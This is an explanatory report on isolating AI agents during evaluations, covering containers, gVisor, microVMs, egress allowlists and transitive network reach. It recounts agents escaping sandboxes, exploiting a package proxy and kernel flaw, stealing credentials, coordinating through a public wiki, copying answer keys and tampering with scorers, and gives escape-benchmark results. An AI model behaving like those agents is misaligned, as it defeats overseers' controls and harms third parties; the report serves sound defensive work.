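After the incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims like "You do not have internet access". Both wordings have the same effect while the network is closed. But if someone has left a connection open, the claim is false and doesn't forbid the model from using it.

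The claim is then false, and a model that discovers the connection can conclude either that the testers made a mistake or that the internet it sees is an imitation. The second conclusion lets the model keep believing the testers and continue the task, and it makes an attack look harmless. The claim also contains no prohibition, so a model that realises the internet is real has learned only that its testers were misinformed.

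An instruction applies whatever the state of the network, so a model that finds an open connection can still do what its testers asked without first determining whether the internet is real. For the same reason, Anthropic wants prompts to list the permitted targets and actions. Such a list would have helped Opus 4.7, whose mistake was about what it was permitted to do.

The scope reminder became less effective as more turns followed it. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 55% after one further turn and 40% after three. The incidents ran to well over a thousand actions each, so the model would have read a sentence at the top of the prompt long before most of them. Repeating the scope during a run may help, although the ExploitGym agents discussed their restriction at length and broke it anyway.

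OpenAI reports the largest effect of any such measure, saying that its production harness and standing instructions can cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the wording of the instructions contributed. The company also describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding product, in another. Because OpenAI says "can", the figure describes a favourable case, and the average reduction may be much smaller.

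### How much pressure a boundary can be spared

If the full 100-fold reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. This is only an illustration, because so few agents might never have formed a working group. But seven might have been enough to begin the intrusion, since a single agent found both the first working Hugging Face tokens and the flaw that exposed the company's production credentials. Developers run these tests at such a large scale that even a rare tendency will eventually appear.

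Better tasks would probably reduce the pressure more than any other single change, because the message board's traffic was so strongly concentrated on the unsolved ones. Evaluators can discard many broken tasks by checking that they are solvable before a run, but this check misses tasks that break later, as those given to the internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 did. A permitted way to quit covers these cases and adds almost no overhead, though the reruns suggest that it works best immediately after the failure, before the model has reasoned its way to an alternative.

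Training has a broader effect than prompting because it shapes what a model does in situations that prompt writers didn't foresee. It also has a commercial cost, since customers want models that persist when a task gets difficult. OpenAI calls persistence crucial for complex work but acknowledges that it amplifies misalignment. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with Mythos 5 and chose usability. It says it won't accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models, but outsiders can't easily check that before a test begins.

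A network rule that blocks every path to the outside works the same whether the agent thinks the internet is real, has forgotten its instructions or has 1,200 collaborators urging it on. OpenAI's experience shows that determined agents can wear down such a boundary, which is a good reason to give them fewer motives for trying. But testers can't know in advance how hard a new model will try to get out. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Tests are partly meant to find out how a model behaves, so their safety can't depend on the model behaving well.

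## How should the code an agent runs be separated from its host?

The host is the computer that runs a sandbox. Code from a capable agent needs at least a virtual machine between it and the host, with a container inside that machine as a further barrier. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice for containers in general, and the paper's tests of recent models support that advice. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet without taking over a host, so what separate runs share and where the testers keep their own programs and keys matter just as much.

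### From filters to separate machines

A program opens files and network connections by sending the kernel requests called system calls. Linux has several hundred kinds, and the kernel code that handles any of them may contain a flaw. The forms of isolation differ mainly in which kernel receives the agent's system calls.

The lightest form of isolation runs the agent's program on the host's kernel and restricts what the program can do. In Linux, seccomp filters system calls and Landlock limits access to files. Both add almost no start-up time and let programs run at close to full speed. But the program can attack the same kernel that enforces the restrictions, so a flaw in any permitted call can defeat them. gVisor, an open-source project that offers a rival form of isolation, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Testers can narrow the filter if they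 know which calls a program needs, but an agent that installs and compiles software of its own choosing may need nearly all of them.

Some agent products filter the text of commands instead, which is weaker still. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. An automated search found ways round 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists, depending on the kind of bypass. Lists of permitted commands can fail too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial coding assistant whose list included commands that could start other programs.

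A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the other processes on the machine. It starts quickly because it needs no new kernel, and it slows programs down only slightly. But it leaves the host's kernel exposed, and Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel flaw is therefore enough to escape. A mistake in the container's settings or a flaw in the software that starts containers can also be enough. Rashidi cites a flaw in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes depend on. The flaw, since repaired, let a specially made container reach the host's files.

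gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, written from scratch in the language Go, that answers the agent's system calls itself. If the agent's code asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the call. Other requests do require help from the host. gVisor then makes its own calls from a short list and doesn't pass the agent's call through.

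An attacker would have to break gVisor's kernel and then the host's, and the two share no code. A flaw in the software that launches containers could still defeat this protection by letting a container start without gVisor. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and they can't use kernel features that its developers haven't rebuilt. gVisor is unsuitable for the target in a test of Linux kernel flaws, which needs the real kernel.

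A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls its few connections to the host. Firecracker runs small virtual machines, called microVMs, with very few simulated devices. Kata Containers puts containers inside small virtual machines so that existing container tools still work. A flaw in the hypervisor or in a simulated device can break the isolation in both. In their introduction, gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but their *Security Model* is more cautious because simulated devices can be more complicated than a system call.

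The main drawbacks of a virtual machine are the memory set aside for it and the time its kernel takes to boot. MicroVMs need less memory and boot faster, often in less than a second. Podala Narasimha describes hiding the remaining delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes running before anyone needs them.

Separate physical machines share no kernel, hypervisor or processor, so they also prevent side-channel attacks through shared hardware, in which a program infers secret data from the side effects of other programs' work. gVisor's developers warn that one processor flaw exposes a virtual machine to another on the same core. An attack could still spread through anything that both machines can contact, such as a management service, where one flaw may be enough. Programs run at full speed, but wiping and restarting a physical machine takes minutes, and few developers could provide one for each of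 the tens of thousands of agents in a large evaluation. Separate machines are more practical for the harness, the scorer and stored keys. A "separate" machine rented from a cloud company is often a virtual machine on a shared host, so testers need to check which kind they are renting.

Graphics processors complicate the choice. Most agent tests don't need one in the sandbox, because the model runs on its developer's servers, but a task that involves training a small model might. Code in a container can use the host's graphics driver at nearly full speed, but this exposes another large piece of kernel software to the agent. gVisor has to support the driver's interface itself, so only some cards and functions work. A virtual machine can be given a whole card, but other virtual machines can't use that card at the same time. Not every microVM program supports this.

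Developers have little published evidence for weighing these drawbacks against the protection. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs and permission systems against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design includes no measurements of speed or successful attacks. A developer choosing between gVisor and microVMs will probably have to time their own tasks under both.

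### One kernel flaw under each form

The table shows what should happen under each form of separation, based on its design, if an agent has a working exploit for a Linux flaw like the one OpenAI's agents used on 19 July. It assumes that every Linux kernel involved is unpatched.

| Form | What the exploit gives the agent | What the agent still needs to control the host |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp and Landlock | Control of the host, unless the filter blocks a call the exploit needs | Nothing |
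| Container | Control of the host and all its other containers, with the same exception if it has a filter | Nothing |
| gVisor | Probably nothing, because gVisor's kernel answers the call and doesn't contain the flawed code | A flaw in gVisor's kernel, then a way to attack the host's kernel with the few calls gVisor may make |
| MicroVM | Control of the microVM and everything in it | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device |
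| Separate machine | Control of the whole machine on which the agent's code runs | A flaw or usable credential in something that both machines can contact |

Landlock offers little protection here. Its rules might prevent the agent from opening a file the exploit needs, but once the agent controls the kernel, it can ignore them. Updating the kernel would stop this exploit in every row, but it wouldn't protect against flaws found later.

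The exploit works completely inside the microVM. The agent becomes root and has control of any filter, monitor or firewall there, so protection has to come from safeguards outside the microVM. OpenAI's outbound network rules met this condition on 9 July.

### How often models escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models break out of containers. The researchers planted a known weakness in each of its 18 set-ups. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software or settings for a single container, and six in the kernel. The flag that the agent must reach is outside the container but inside a virtual machine, which still encloses an agent that escapes the container. The agent knows that it should escape but doesn't know which weakness it faces.

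The models made five attempts at each set-up. Marchand and colleagues first gave them 2.5 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt, then tested newer models with 100 million. The table's rates for the newer models are calculated from counts of failed attempts, assuming 90 attempts per model.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
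| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model had solved the hardest set-ups, which would take an experienced professional one or two hours. Within two months of the benchmark's publication, the researchers found that Mythos Preview could escape from each of the 18 set-ups at least once. They compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5, although elsewhere they give its success rate as 49%. Both figures could be right if Opus 4.5 escaped at least once from ten of the 18 set-ups (56%) and succeeded in 49% of its individual attempts.

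Part of the improvement probably comes from the larger token budget, because success in the first round rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. The table may understate what Mythos Preview can do, because in all 14 of its failures it had crashed its own sandbox and could no longer run commands. GPT-5.2's low score may also understate its ability, because in 92.3% of its failures it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out.

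Every set-up had a planted weakness, nobody was monitoring the agent and its instructions were to escape, so a developer that updates its software and checks its settings should do considerably better than these rates. But the planted weaknesses are of kinds that occur in real systems, and many attempts in the first round cost only about a dollar. Large evaluations also give agents thousands of chances to find a mistake. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary containers run with Docker, the most common container software, as insufficient by default.

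The benchmark shows how easily people misconfigure virtual machines. While developing it, the researchers found four unintended escape routes. Two used a default login they had left on the surrounding virtual machine, so the agents could log in without exploiting a flaw in it. The benchmark doesn't measure how well virtual machines resist attack, because attacks on the hypervisor were outside its scope.

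### What developers use

Many agent harnesses don't even provide a container. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects as of March 2026. 17% ran the agent's commands directly on the host with no isolation, 45% only ran them in a separate process, and 31% used containers. The remaining 7% used WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run inside a small runtime and can use only the functions it provides. WebAssembly can be a tight sandbox, but it suits single tools better than an agent that needs a full Linux command line.

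In Wei's survey, 62% of the projects offered less protection than a container. The survey doesn't show how people actually run these harnesses, because it has no category for virtual machines and users can put any of the harnesses inside one. The percentages are best treated as approximate, because some of Wei's figures conflict. One table implies that 89% of projects combine container isolation with formal safety policies, but only 83% have any isolation.

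On 20 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI adopted a stricter rule that required a microVM for every workload in the research environment where the agents had been running. It also blocked all outbound connections at first and later removed Artifactory, the package proxy, from that environment. The longer-term plan in OpenAI's technical report is narrower than the emergency rule, requiring virtual machines only for "high-risk or untrusted model code". The report doesn't explain how OpenAI decides which code is high-risk. This matters because the first agents to misuse Artifactory were working on tasks unrelated to hacking.

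The ExploitGym sandboxes were already inside virtual machines in July, and OpenAI reports no case of an agent breaking through a hypervisor. The kernel exploit of 19 July involved a container running Artifactory, a supporting service. A rule covering only the agents' sandboxes would not have applied to this container, so OpenAI's plan also requires the company to isolate, restrict or replace the services that sandboxes can still contact.

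In August 2025, AISI released *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of free plugins for Inspect that let evaluators choose a type of isolation. One plugin uses Docker and is the easiest to set up. Another uses Kubernetes for larger environments, and a third uses Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations. AISI has helped METR, the research company Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt these tools.

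At the time, AISI mainly worried that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure. SandboxEscapeBench has since weakened the case for using the Docker plugin in any test of a leading model's hacking skills. The toolkit leaves the choice of isolation to each evaluation's technical staff and the senior person responsible for it, so an evaluator can use Inspect and still choose too little.

### Keeping runs apart

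A virtual machine protects the host from a run, but testers also have to protect runs from each other, including runs at different times. The simplest method is to create a new environment for each run and destroy it and its storage afterwards.

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested a commercial platform for building agents and found that data persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read what another had left behind. Podala Narasimha cites this risk as a reason to use a new sandbox for each session.

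Giving an agent a fresh environment needn't be slow. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a design that saves only the differences between an agent's successive states and can restore an earlier state in under ten milliseconds. But a reset doesn't remove what the agent has written outside the sandbox, such as the signing key that OpenAI's agents left in the package store.

A simple calculation shows why strong walls around each run don't help much if all the runs share one service. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 runs, each in its own microVM, and each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking whatever it attacks. If all of them attack their own walls, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

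1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

On average, one agent in the whole evaluation gets out of its microVM, and the other runs stay protected unless they share its host. If all the agents attack a shared package store instead, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%, but a success affects every run that uses the store, so the average number of runs exposed rises from one to about 6,300. Making the microVMs ten times harder to break wouldn't reduce the 6,300, because the agents aren't attacking the microVMs.

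This calculation optimistically assumes that agents work independently. OpenAI's agents used the shared store to pass on what they had learned, so each failed attempt could help the next. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if they can exploit a flaw in a service within reach.

Separate runs should therefore have no shared place to write. Removing the upload credential isn't enough, because OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board in July without it. Testers can give each run its own package cache and delete the cache with the sandbox, though this uses more storage and repeats downloads. They can also prepare a fixed collection of packages that agents can read but can't add to, even indirectly. This uses fewer resources, but a task will fail if a package it needs is missing, so testers would need to check each task against the collection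 beforehand.

### The harness, the scorer and the keys

An agent that can change the harness can change its own instructions, limits or result. Even when the harness runs outside the sandbox, as in Inspect, it still has to receive the output of each command. AISI warned in 2025 that agents might one day use this channel for injection attacks, in which crafted output makes the receiving program run code. A harness therefore needs to treat everything from the sandbox as hostile, including the output of commands that look harmless.

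Many products lack even this division. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used personal assistants that can run commands on their owners' computers. All four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could also switch off the restrictions.

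The scorer needs its own protection, because it decides whether the agent has succeeded. OpenAI found that its models had tried to inject malicious code into the evaluator's container, tamper with the record of their runs and print text designed to mislead the scorer. None of the tampering OpenAI observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors read. Running the scorer in a separate virtual machine helps against malicious code, especially if the scorer starts only after the agent has stopped and receives only the submitted answer. This can't protect a language-model scorer from misleading text, because it has to read what the agent wrote. For tasks with a flag, a program that compares the submitted flag with the correct one is much harder to deceive, although it can't tell how the agent got the flag.

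Keys should stay outside the sandbox wherever possible. The harness makes the model calls, so it can hold the key for the model. Podala Narasimha recommends switching off the identity token that Kubernetes places in containers by default. This would have been useful at Hugging Face, where agents used a worker's token to move into other systems. Certificates and settings can also help an intruder. On the platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the containers held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. In the coding assistant, a container could read cloud storage that held copies of customers' code. The assistant's developers had assumed that the company's existing cloud set-up was secure enough because it had hosted other applications.

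Some tasks require an agent to build or start containers. Giving the agent access to the host's container service would recreate the weakness that o1-preview used in 2024. The University of Cambridge's technical guide *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes a safer arrangement, in which each microVM has its own container service that can't see or control anything on the host. When a user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays on the host.

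*Airlock*, a design by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) of Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. It uses protections in the processor to shield them from each other and from the host. The supervisor holds the credentials and checks every request for a file or network connection. Even if the agent takes complete control of its own virtual machine, it can't read the credentials or change the rules.

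In a prototype of Airlock on a small development board, file operations lost less than 15% of their performance overall, although small writes lost more. Network throughput fell by 51 to 70% compared with a supervisor in the same virtual machine. The researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks, which is plausible for work that is mostly running commands and waiting for a model. But the prototype depends on a feature of Arm processors, and a version for AMD or Intel servers would need those companies' cooperation. Airlock also can't prevent an agent from misusing a remote service it is allowed to contact.

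## How can outbound connections be limited while the test still works?

Egress control means deciding which network traffic may leave an environment and blocking the rest. A supervisor like Airlock's can enforce a list of permitted connections, but someone has to write the list. A sandbox with no connections is the easiest to defend, but many tasks fail without software packages or documentation, and some agents need to connect to their own model. Testers therefore have to find out what a task needs and supply it without giving access to anything else.

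### From a closed network to permitted requests

The safest starting point is to block every connection and then add exceptions. A list of forbidden destinations fails as soon as an agent finds a destination the testers didn't think of, as Mythos 5 did with PyPI. Podala Narasimha starts by blocking connections in both directions, so outsiders can't connect to the sandbox either. Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default during a security drive that began in April 2026, but it acknowledges that the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

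The exceptions usually include name lookup, because programs refer to a server by name and use the domain name system (DNS) to find its numerical address. A lookup can also carry data out. DNS sends an unfamiliar name to a server controlled by the domain's owner, who can read whatever the name contains. Podala Narasimha's sample policy confines agents to the cluster's DNS service but lets them look up any name, so data can still get out this way. A stricter service would answer only for names on the allowlist.

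Name lookup also has to happen outside the agent's control. *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, describes an episode that began in May 2026, when OpenAI agents were answering timed questions with information from the web. Their traffic went through a proxy that recognised some approved servers by the ending of their names and didn't check that the names were genuine. The agents controlled name lookup inside their own container, so they could get forbidden requests past the proxy. Within twenty minutes of one agent posting the method, four others had reproduced it. A proxy that looks up each name itself and connects only to the address it finds would not have this weakness.

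Allowlists need to use domain names because large services change their addresses often, but cloud providers' support for filtering by name is uneven. According to Podala Narasimha, the network rules built into Amazon's Kubernetes service can't filter by name, so customers have to add other software or a proxy. Microsoft sells name filtering as an extra and warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one group of containers. Google limits each name to 50 addresses. A busy package service could run into such limits, and the failed downloads would look to an agent like a broken task.

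Allowing a whole site by name can also permit too much. GitHub hosts software that many tasks need, but it also hosts benchmark solutions, and Kimi K3 copied the answer key for its test from there over a permitted connection. Testers can narrow an exception further by restricting the type of request. A GET request normally asks for content, and a POST request normally submits it. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI restricted agents to GET requests so that they could read the web without posting to it.

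This failed when the agents found DSEWiki, a dormant German programming wiki whose old software also accepts edits through GET requests. They reached it on 24 May, after two weeks of trying to write to public pages elsewhere, and used it to exchange answers. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports about 18,000 posts in total across the sites outside researchers examined. The agents didn't have to break into the wiki, and their task had nothing to do with hacking. TNW points out that the difference between the two request types is only a convention. Even a request that changes nothing on the receiving server sends out the text in its address.

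Restrictions on an internal service can be much tighter, because its operator knows what each function does. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), by security researchers at the software-development company GitLab, recommends blocking every function of a package proxy that package installation doesn't need, including administration and token renewal. This would have closed the flaw that gave OpenAI's agents administrator rights in June. It might not have prevented the second takeover, on 13 July, because that flaw was in the code that handles Ruby packages. Testers can switch off package formats that their tasks don't use, but the others must keep working.

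Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary firewall can identify the server a sandbox contacts but can't read the request. An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, checks it and opens its own encrypted connection to the destination. Podala Narasimha recommends one for the few sandboxes that need the internet. An agent can still encrypt its data before sending it, as OpenAI's agents did with some of the files they stored in public, so the proxy can't read everything. The proxy is also a valuable target for attackers because it can read the credentials sent through it.

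Like any other safeguard, these rules belong outside the machine where the agent's code runs. The agent must also be unable to reach them from elsewhere. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents have no network route to the service that manages the cluster, and separate tool servers make any changes for them. After its agents created public load balancers on 19 July, OpenAI blocked the creation of more and deleted the private network links between its sandboxes and WebCache.

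### Calculating transitive reach

Every rule described so far applies to a single connection, but an agent can combine several. OpenAI meant its package proxy to use the internet only to fetch packages, but evidently no network rule enforced this. GitLab concludes more generally that if a workload can take over an allowlisted destination, it can reach everything that destination can reach.

Testers can work out this transitive reach before a run. They draw every machine or service as a node and every permitted connection as an arrow. They then mark as a relay each node that an agent could take over or could get to forward its requests. The sandbox is a relay from the start, because the agent runs its own commands there. The calculation goes in rounds:

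R₀ = {sandbox}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ together with every node that an arrow connects to from a relay in Rₖ

The procedure stops when a round adds no nodes. The transitive reach is the final set without the sandbox. Every round before the last adds at least one node, so the number of rounds never exceeds the number of nodes in the network.

Deciding which nodes are relays is the difficult part. A package proxy with no known flaws may still be one, since OpenAI's agents found flaws that the maker didn't know about. It's safer to mark every service that runs complicated software as a relay. If a service has no outgoing arrows, an agent that takes it over can't use it to reach anything else, so removing a connection is more dependable than repairing the service behind it.

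The map's arrows must also show where data flows. If other machines read what a service stores, the map needs an arrow from the service to each of them, even though those machines open the connections. Without these arrows, the map wouldn't show how OpenAI's agents communicated through the package store.

Consider a network with five nodes: a sandbox, a package proxy, a model interface, a credential store and the internet. The model interface is the service through which programs exchange text with the model, and the sandbox needs it here because the agent's own program runs inside. The network has five connections:

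- sandbox to package proxy
- sandbox to model interface
- package proxy to internet
- package proxy to credential store
- model interface to internet, for web searches

Suppose the proxy and the model interface are both relays. The first round adds these two nodes, the second adds the credential store and the internet, and the third adds nothing. The sandbox's allowlist has two entries, but its transitive reach contains all four other nodes. The table shows what happens when testers remove each connection on its own, and then several together.

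| Connection removed | Transitive reach | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proxy, model interface, credential store, internet | None |
| Proxy to internet | All four, because the model interface still leads to the internet | Agents can install only packages that the proxy already holds |
| Model interface to internet | All four, because the proxy still leads to the internet | The model can't search the web |
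| Proxy to credential store | Proxy, model interface, internet | An operator has to supply the proxy's credentials another way |
| Sandbox to proxy | Model interface, internet | Agents can't install packages during the run |
| Sandbox to model interface | Proxy, credential store, internet | The agent's program has to run outside the sandbox |
| Both connections to the internet | Proxy, model interface, credential store | Stored packages only, no web search |
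| Both connections to the internet, and proxy to credential store | Proxy, model interface | Stored packages only, no web search, credentials supplied another way |

Removing either internet connection alone doesn't change what the test environment can reach. A team that cut off its package proxy after an incident could easily believe, wrongly, that it had closed the network. Removing three connections limits the environment to the allowlist, and a test that needs only known packages still runs.

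The AI company Prime Intellect reports in *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* that a model in a supposedly offline sandbox read a public code repository through its model provider's interface, which could fetch web content. Prime Intellect and the maintainers of Inspect have since changed their software to apply the sandbox's restrictions to the interface's web functions too.

Testers can also restrict a connection instead of removing it. GitLab suggests limiting a proxy's outbound traffic to the package collections it serves. On 8 July, this would have stopped OpenAI's agents from loading an open-source project's bug tracker through Artifactory. It is a weaker defence against what happened on 13 July, because the malicious Ruby package came from an outside company that hosts packages for its users, and the proxy could well be allowed to connect to such a company. Many public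 collections accept uploads from anyone, so a permitted source can deliver files that an agent uploaded itself.

GitLab also advises treating an internal service as if it faced the internet whenever untrusted code can contact it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, similarly advises organisations to place gateways between their own networks in different security domains, as well as where their networks meet the internet. By that standard, a package service shared between agents and research staff needs a guarded boundary on the agents' side.

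### Substitutes for a live connection

Most tasks need something from the internet but not full access to it. The main substitutes for full access differ in which connections they still allow and which tests they suit.

| Substitute | Suitable for | What remains open | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed package snapshot | Programming and exploit-writing tasks | Nothing outside the environment | A missing package can make the task impossible |
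| Stored web pages | Research and documentation | Nothing, if the store never fetches a new page | No logins, forms or current information |
| Simulated services | Attacks on companies, package registries or people | Nothing, if the simulation has no outside connection | The agent may notice the imitation |
| Credential broker | Tasks that must use a particular real service | The approved service and whatever it can reach | Permitted calls can still do harm |

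A package snapshot is a fixed collection of packages that helps keep runs apart and makes results easier to compare, because every run gets the same versions. However, the snapshot can also contain the answer to the test. OpenAI found that the vast majority of its models' cheating consisted of finding solutions on public websites or in version history, the record of past changes to a program. If testers copy that history into the sandbox along with the code, a model can still read it when the websites are blocked. Prime Intellect deleted the later history from its test project for this reason.

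Stored web pages work the same way if the collection is complete before the run begins. If the cache fetches pages it lacks, an agent can use it to send requests out. OpenAI's new rules for high-risk or untrusted workloads prohibit direct and transitive internet access, and allow only a cached web service where a particular workflow needs one. Other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages, subject to case-by-case approval. The rules for high-risk work are therefore sound only as long as agents in those workloads can't trigger live fetching.

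In a simulation, the agent can attack a target without touching a real system. An imitation of PyPI, which Mythos 5's exercise lacked, is one example. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, a language model invents the results of the agent's actions. This shows what the agent is willing to do, but not whether its exploit would work. A simulated network of real machines can test both, but takes much more preparation.

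Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* shows how much a test in a simulated network can reveal. Agents in an imitation corporate network received routine jobs such as document research and backup maintenance. In the scenarios tested, they found and exploited vulnerabilities without being told to attack anything.

A credential broker suits tasks that must use a real service. It receives the agent's request, decides whether to allow it and makes the call itself. The agent never holds the password or key, so it can't pass it on. Podala Narasimha's version checks the details of a call as well as its type. For example, it can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running but refuse to set the number to zero. This works only if someone has thought of the harmful values in advance. The broker must also be simpler than the services it protects, or, like a package proxy, it will combine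 many functions with valuable credentials.

### OpenShell, a complete design

Nvidia's OpenShell combines several of these controls. Abdollahi and colleagues describe its parts and build Airlock on it. A user creates an agent through a gateway and supplies the credentials it may use and the policies that govern it. A deployment program then starts the agent's sandbox and a separate supervisor, for example in two containers. The program also installs an outer fence that blocks every network path from the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

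Inside the sandbox, a small process without special privileges starts the agent and intercepts its attempts to open connections. OpenShell calls this process a broker, but it isn't a credential broker, because the supervisor holds the secrets.

Suppose the agent tries to download a file from an approved service that requires an access token. The broker intercepts the attempt and forwards it to the supervisor, which checks the destination and request type against the policy. If both are allowed, the supervisor opens the connection. The agent's request contains a fake token, which the supervisor replaces with the real one before sending the request on. The reply returns by the same route. If the agent sends the fake token anywhere else, the recipient can't use it to access the service.

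An agent that defeats the broker can send the supervisor any request, but the supervisor still checks each one and the fence still blocks other routes. The supervisor and the fence therefore provide the boundary, and the broker lets ordinary programs work with the system. In OpenShell's usual arrangement, this boundary depends on the host, because both containers may share its kernel. Airlock avoids sharing a kernel by running the supervisor in a separate virtual machine. The supervisor also opens the channel to the broker and accepts no incoming connections, which gives a hostile sandbox less to attack.

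Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that fake tokens have a weakness, because an approved service may repeat a request in its reply, including the real token that the supervisor inserted. OpenAI lists capturing credentials from such replies among the techniques its agents used in July. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest credentials that work for only one client, so that a copy is useless to anyone else.

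They also timed 12 whole tasks on their prototype, running each six times. The average task took 85.7 seconds with OpenShell in a single virtual machine and 91.4 seconds with Airlock, which is 7% longer. Local work took 33% longer, but agents spent most of each task waiting for the model. Network-heavy tasks took 9% longer overall, though part of this may be chance because the agents happened to take more steps in the Airlock runs. The researchers did not check whether the agents' answers were correct.

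Abdollahi and colleagues write that an agent in Airlock can reach exactly the endpoints its policy allows. This is true of the connections that the supervisor opens, but if one of those endpoints is a package proxy with internet access, the agent's indirect reach is as large as it was at OpenAI in July. OpenShell can enforce a well-chosen list of endpoints, but testers still have to work out what each endpoint can itself reach.

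### The developers' new defaults

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's interface, and the key for that interface should stay outside the environment. Anthropic says it follows the same rule internally. This setup is close to the last row of the five-node table, but without the package proxy. The rule is easy to state and check, which matters when one company sets it and another configures the network. It leaves a gap unless the interface's own web functions are turned off or follow the same restrictions.

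OpenAI's research environment serves many kinds of work, so its plan is more complicated. It puts high-risk and untrusted code behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster's infrastructure. Both layers restrict connections to internal and external destinations. An agent could still bypass both layers through a supporting service, so the plan covers those services too.

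The value of a second layer depends on how independent it really is. Suppose each layer has a one in 100 chance of failing during an evaluation. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Now add a one in 1,000 chance that an agent steals an administrator's credential that controls both layers. The chance of losing both becomes:

1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/909

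The shared credential makes a complete failure about eleven times as likely, even though each layer is otherwise as good as before. These probabilities are invented, but OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a single store on 19 July. Two firewalls under one administrator account may give much less protection than two with separate accounts.

### Does a realistic test need the internet?

In its August post on the incidents, Irregular argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because real attackers use the internet. A test that understates what a model can do may lead the developer to release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, who wants tests to be "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

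TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that Irregular has a stake in the debate, since its own misconfigurations let models onto the internet. That is a reason to examine its argument carefully, but not to reject it. The July intrusion offers the argument some support. OpenAI's agents found leaked credentials, adapted a published kernel exploit and set up a base on an outside company's computers. A sealed test with no substitutes would not have measured any of this, or shown that Mythos 5 could get past PyPI's registration requirements.

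Testers can reproduce much of this offline by planting credentials in an imitation archive, storing a library of published exploits and providing rented machines inside the range. They can't easily reproduce the variety of the real internet, defenders who notice and respond, or people who may or may not fall for a false identity. A test confined to known materials also gives little evidence of whether a model would have found something its testers hadn't thought to include.

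Part of this loss is unavoidable, because strangers have not agreed to take part in an experiment and attacking them for a test is still a real attack. Testers who want to measure deception or the response of defenders can recruit people who consent, or hire a security team to defend a system built for the test. An internet connection adds realism mainly by giving the test access to people and systems that the tester has no right to use.

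Live internet access can also spoil the measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that loopholes in a task are a particular problem when agents can run code or use the internet. ExploitGym withholds the fix for each flaw, but an agent with a browser can look for it in the software's public history. A high score might then reflect skill at exploiting flaws or at searching. Real attackers can search too, so the combined score is useful for some purposes, but it can't replace a score from a closed environment.

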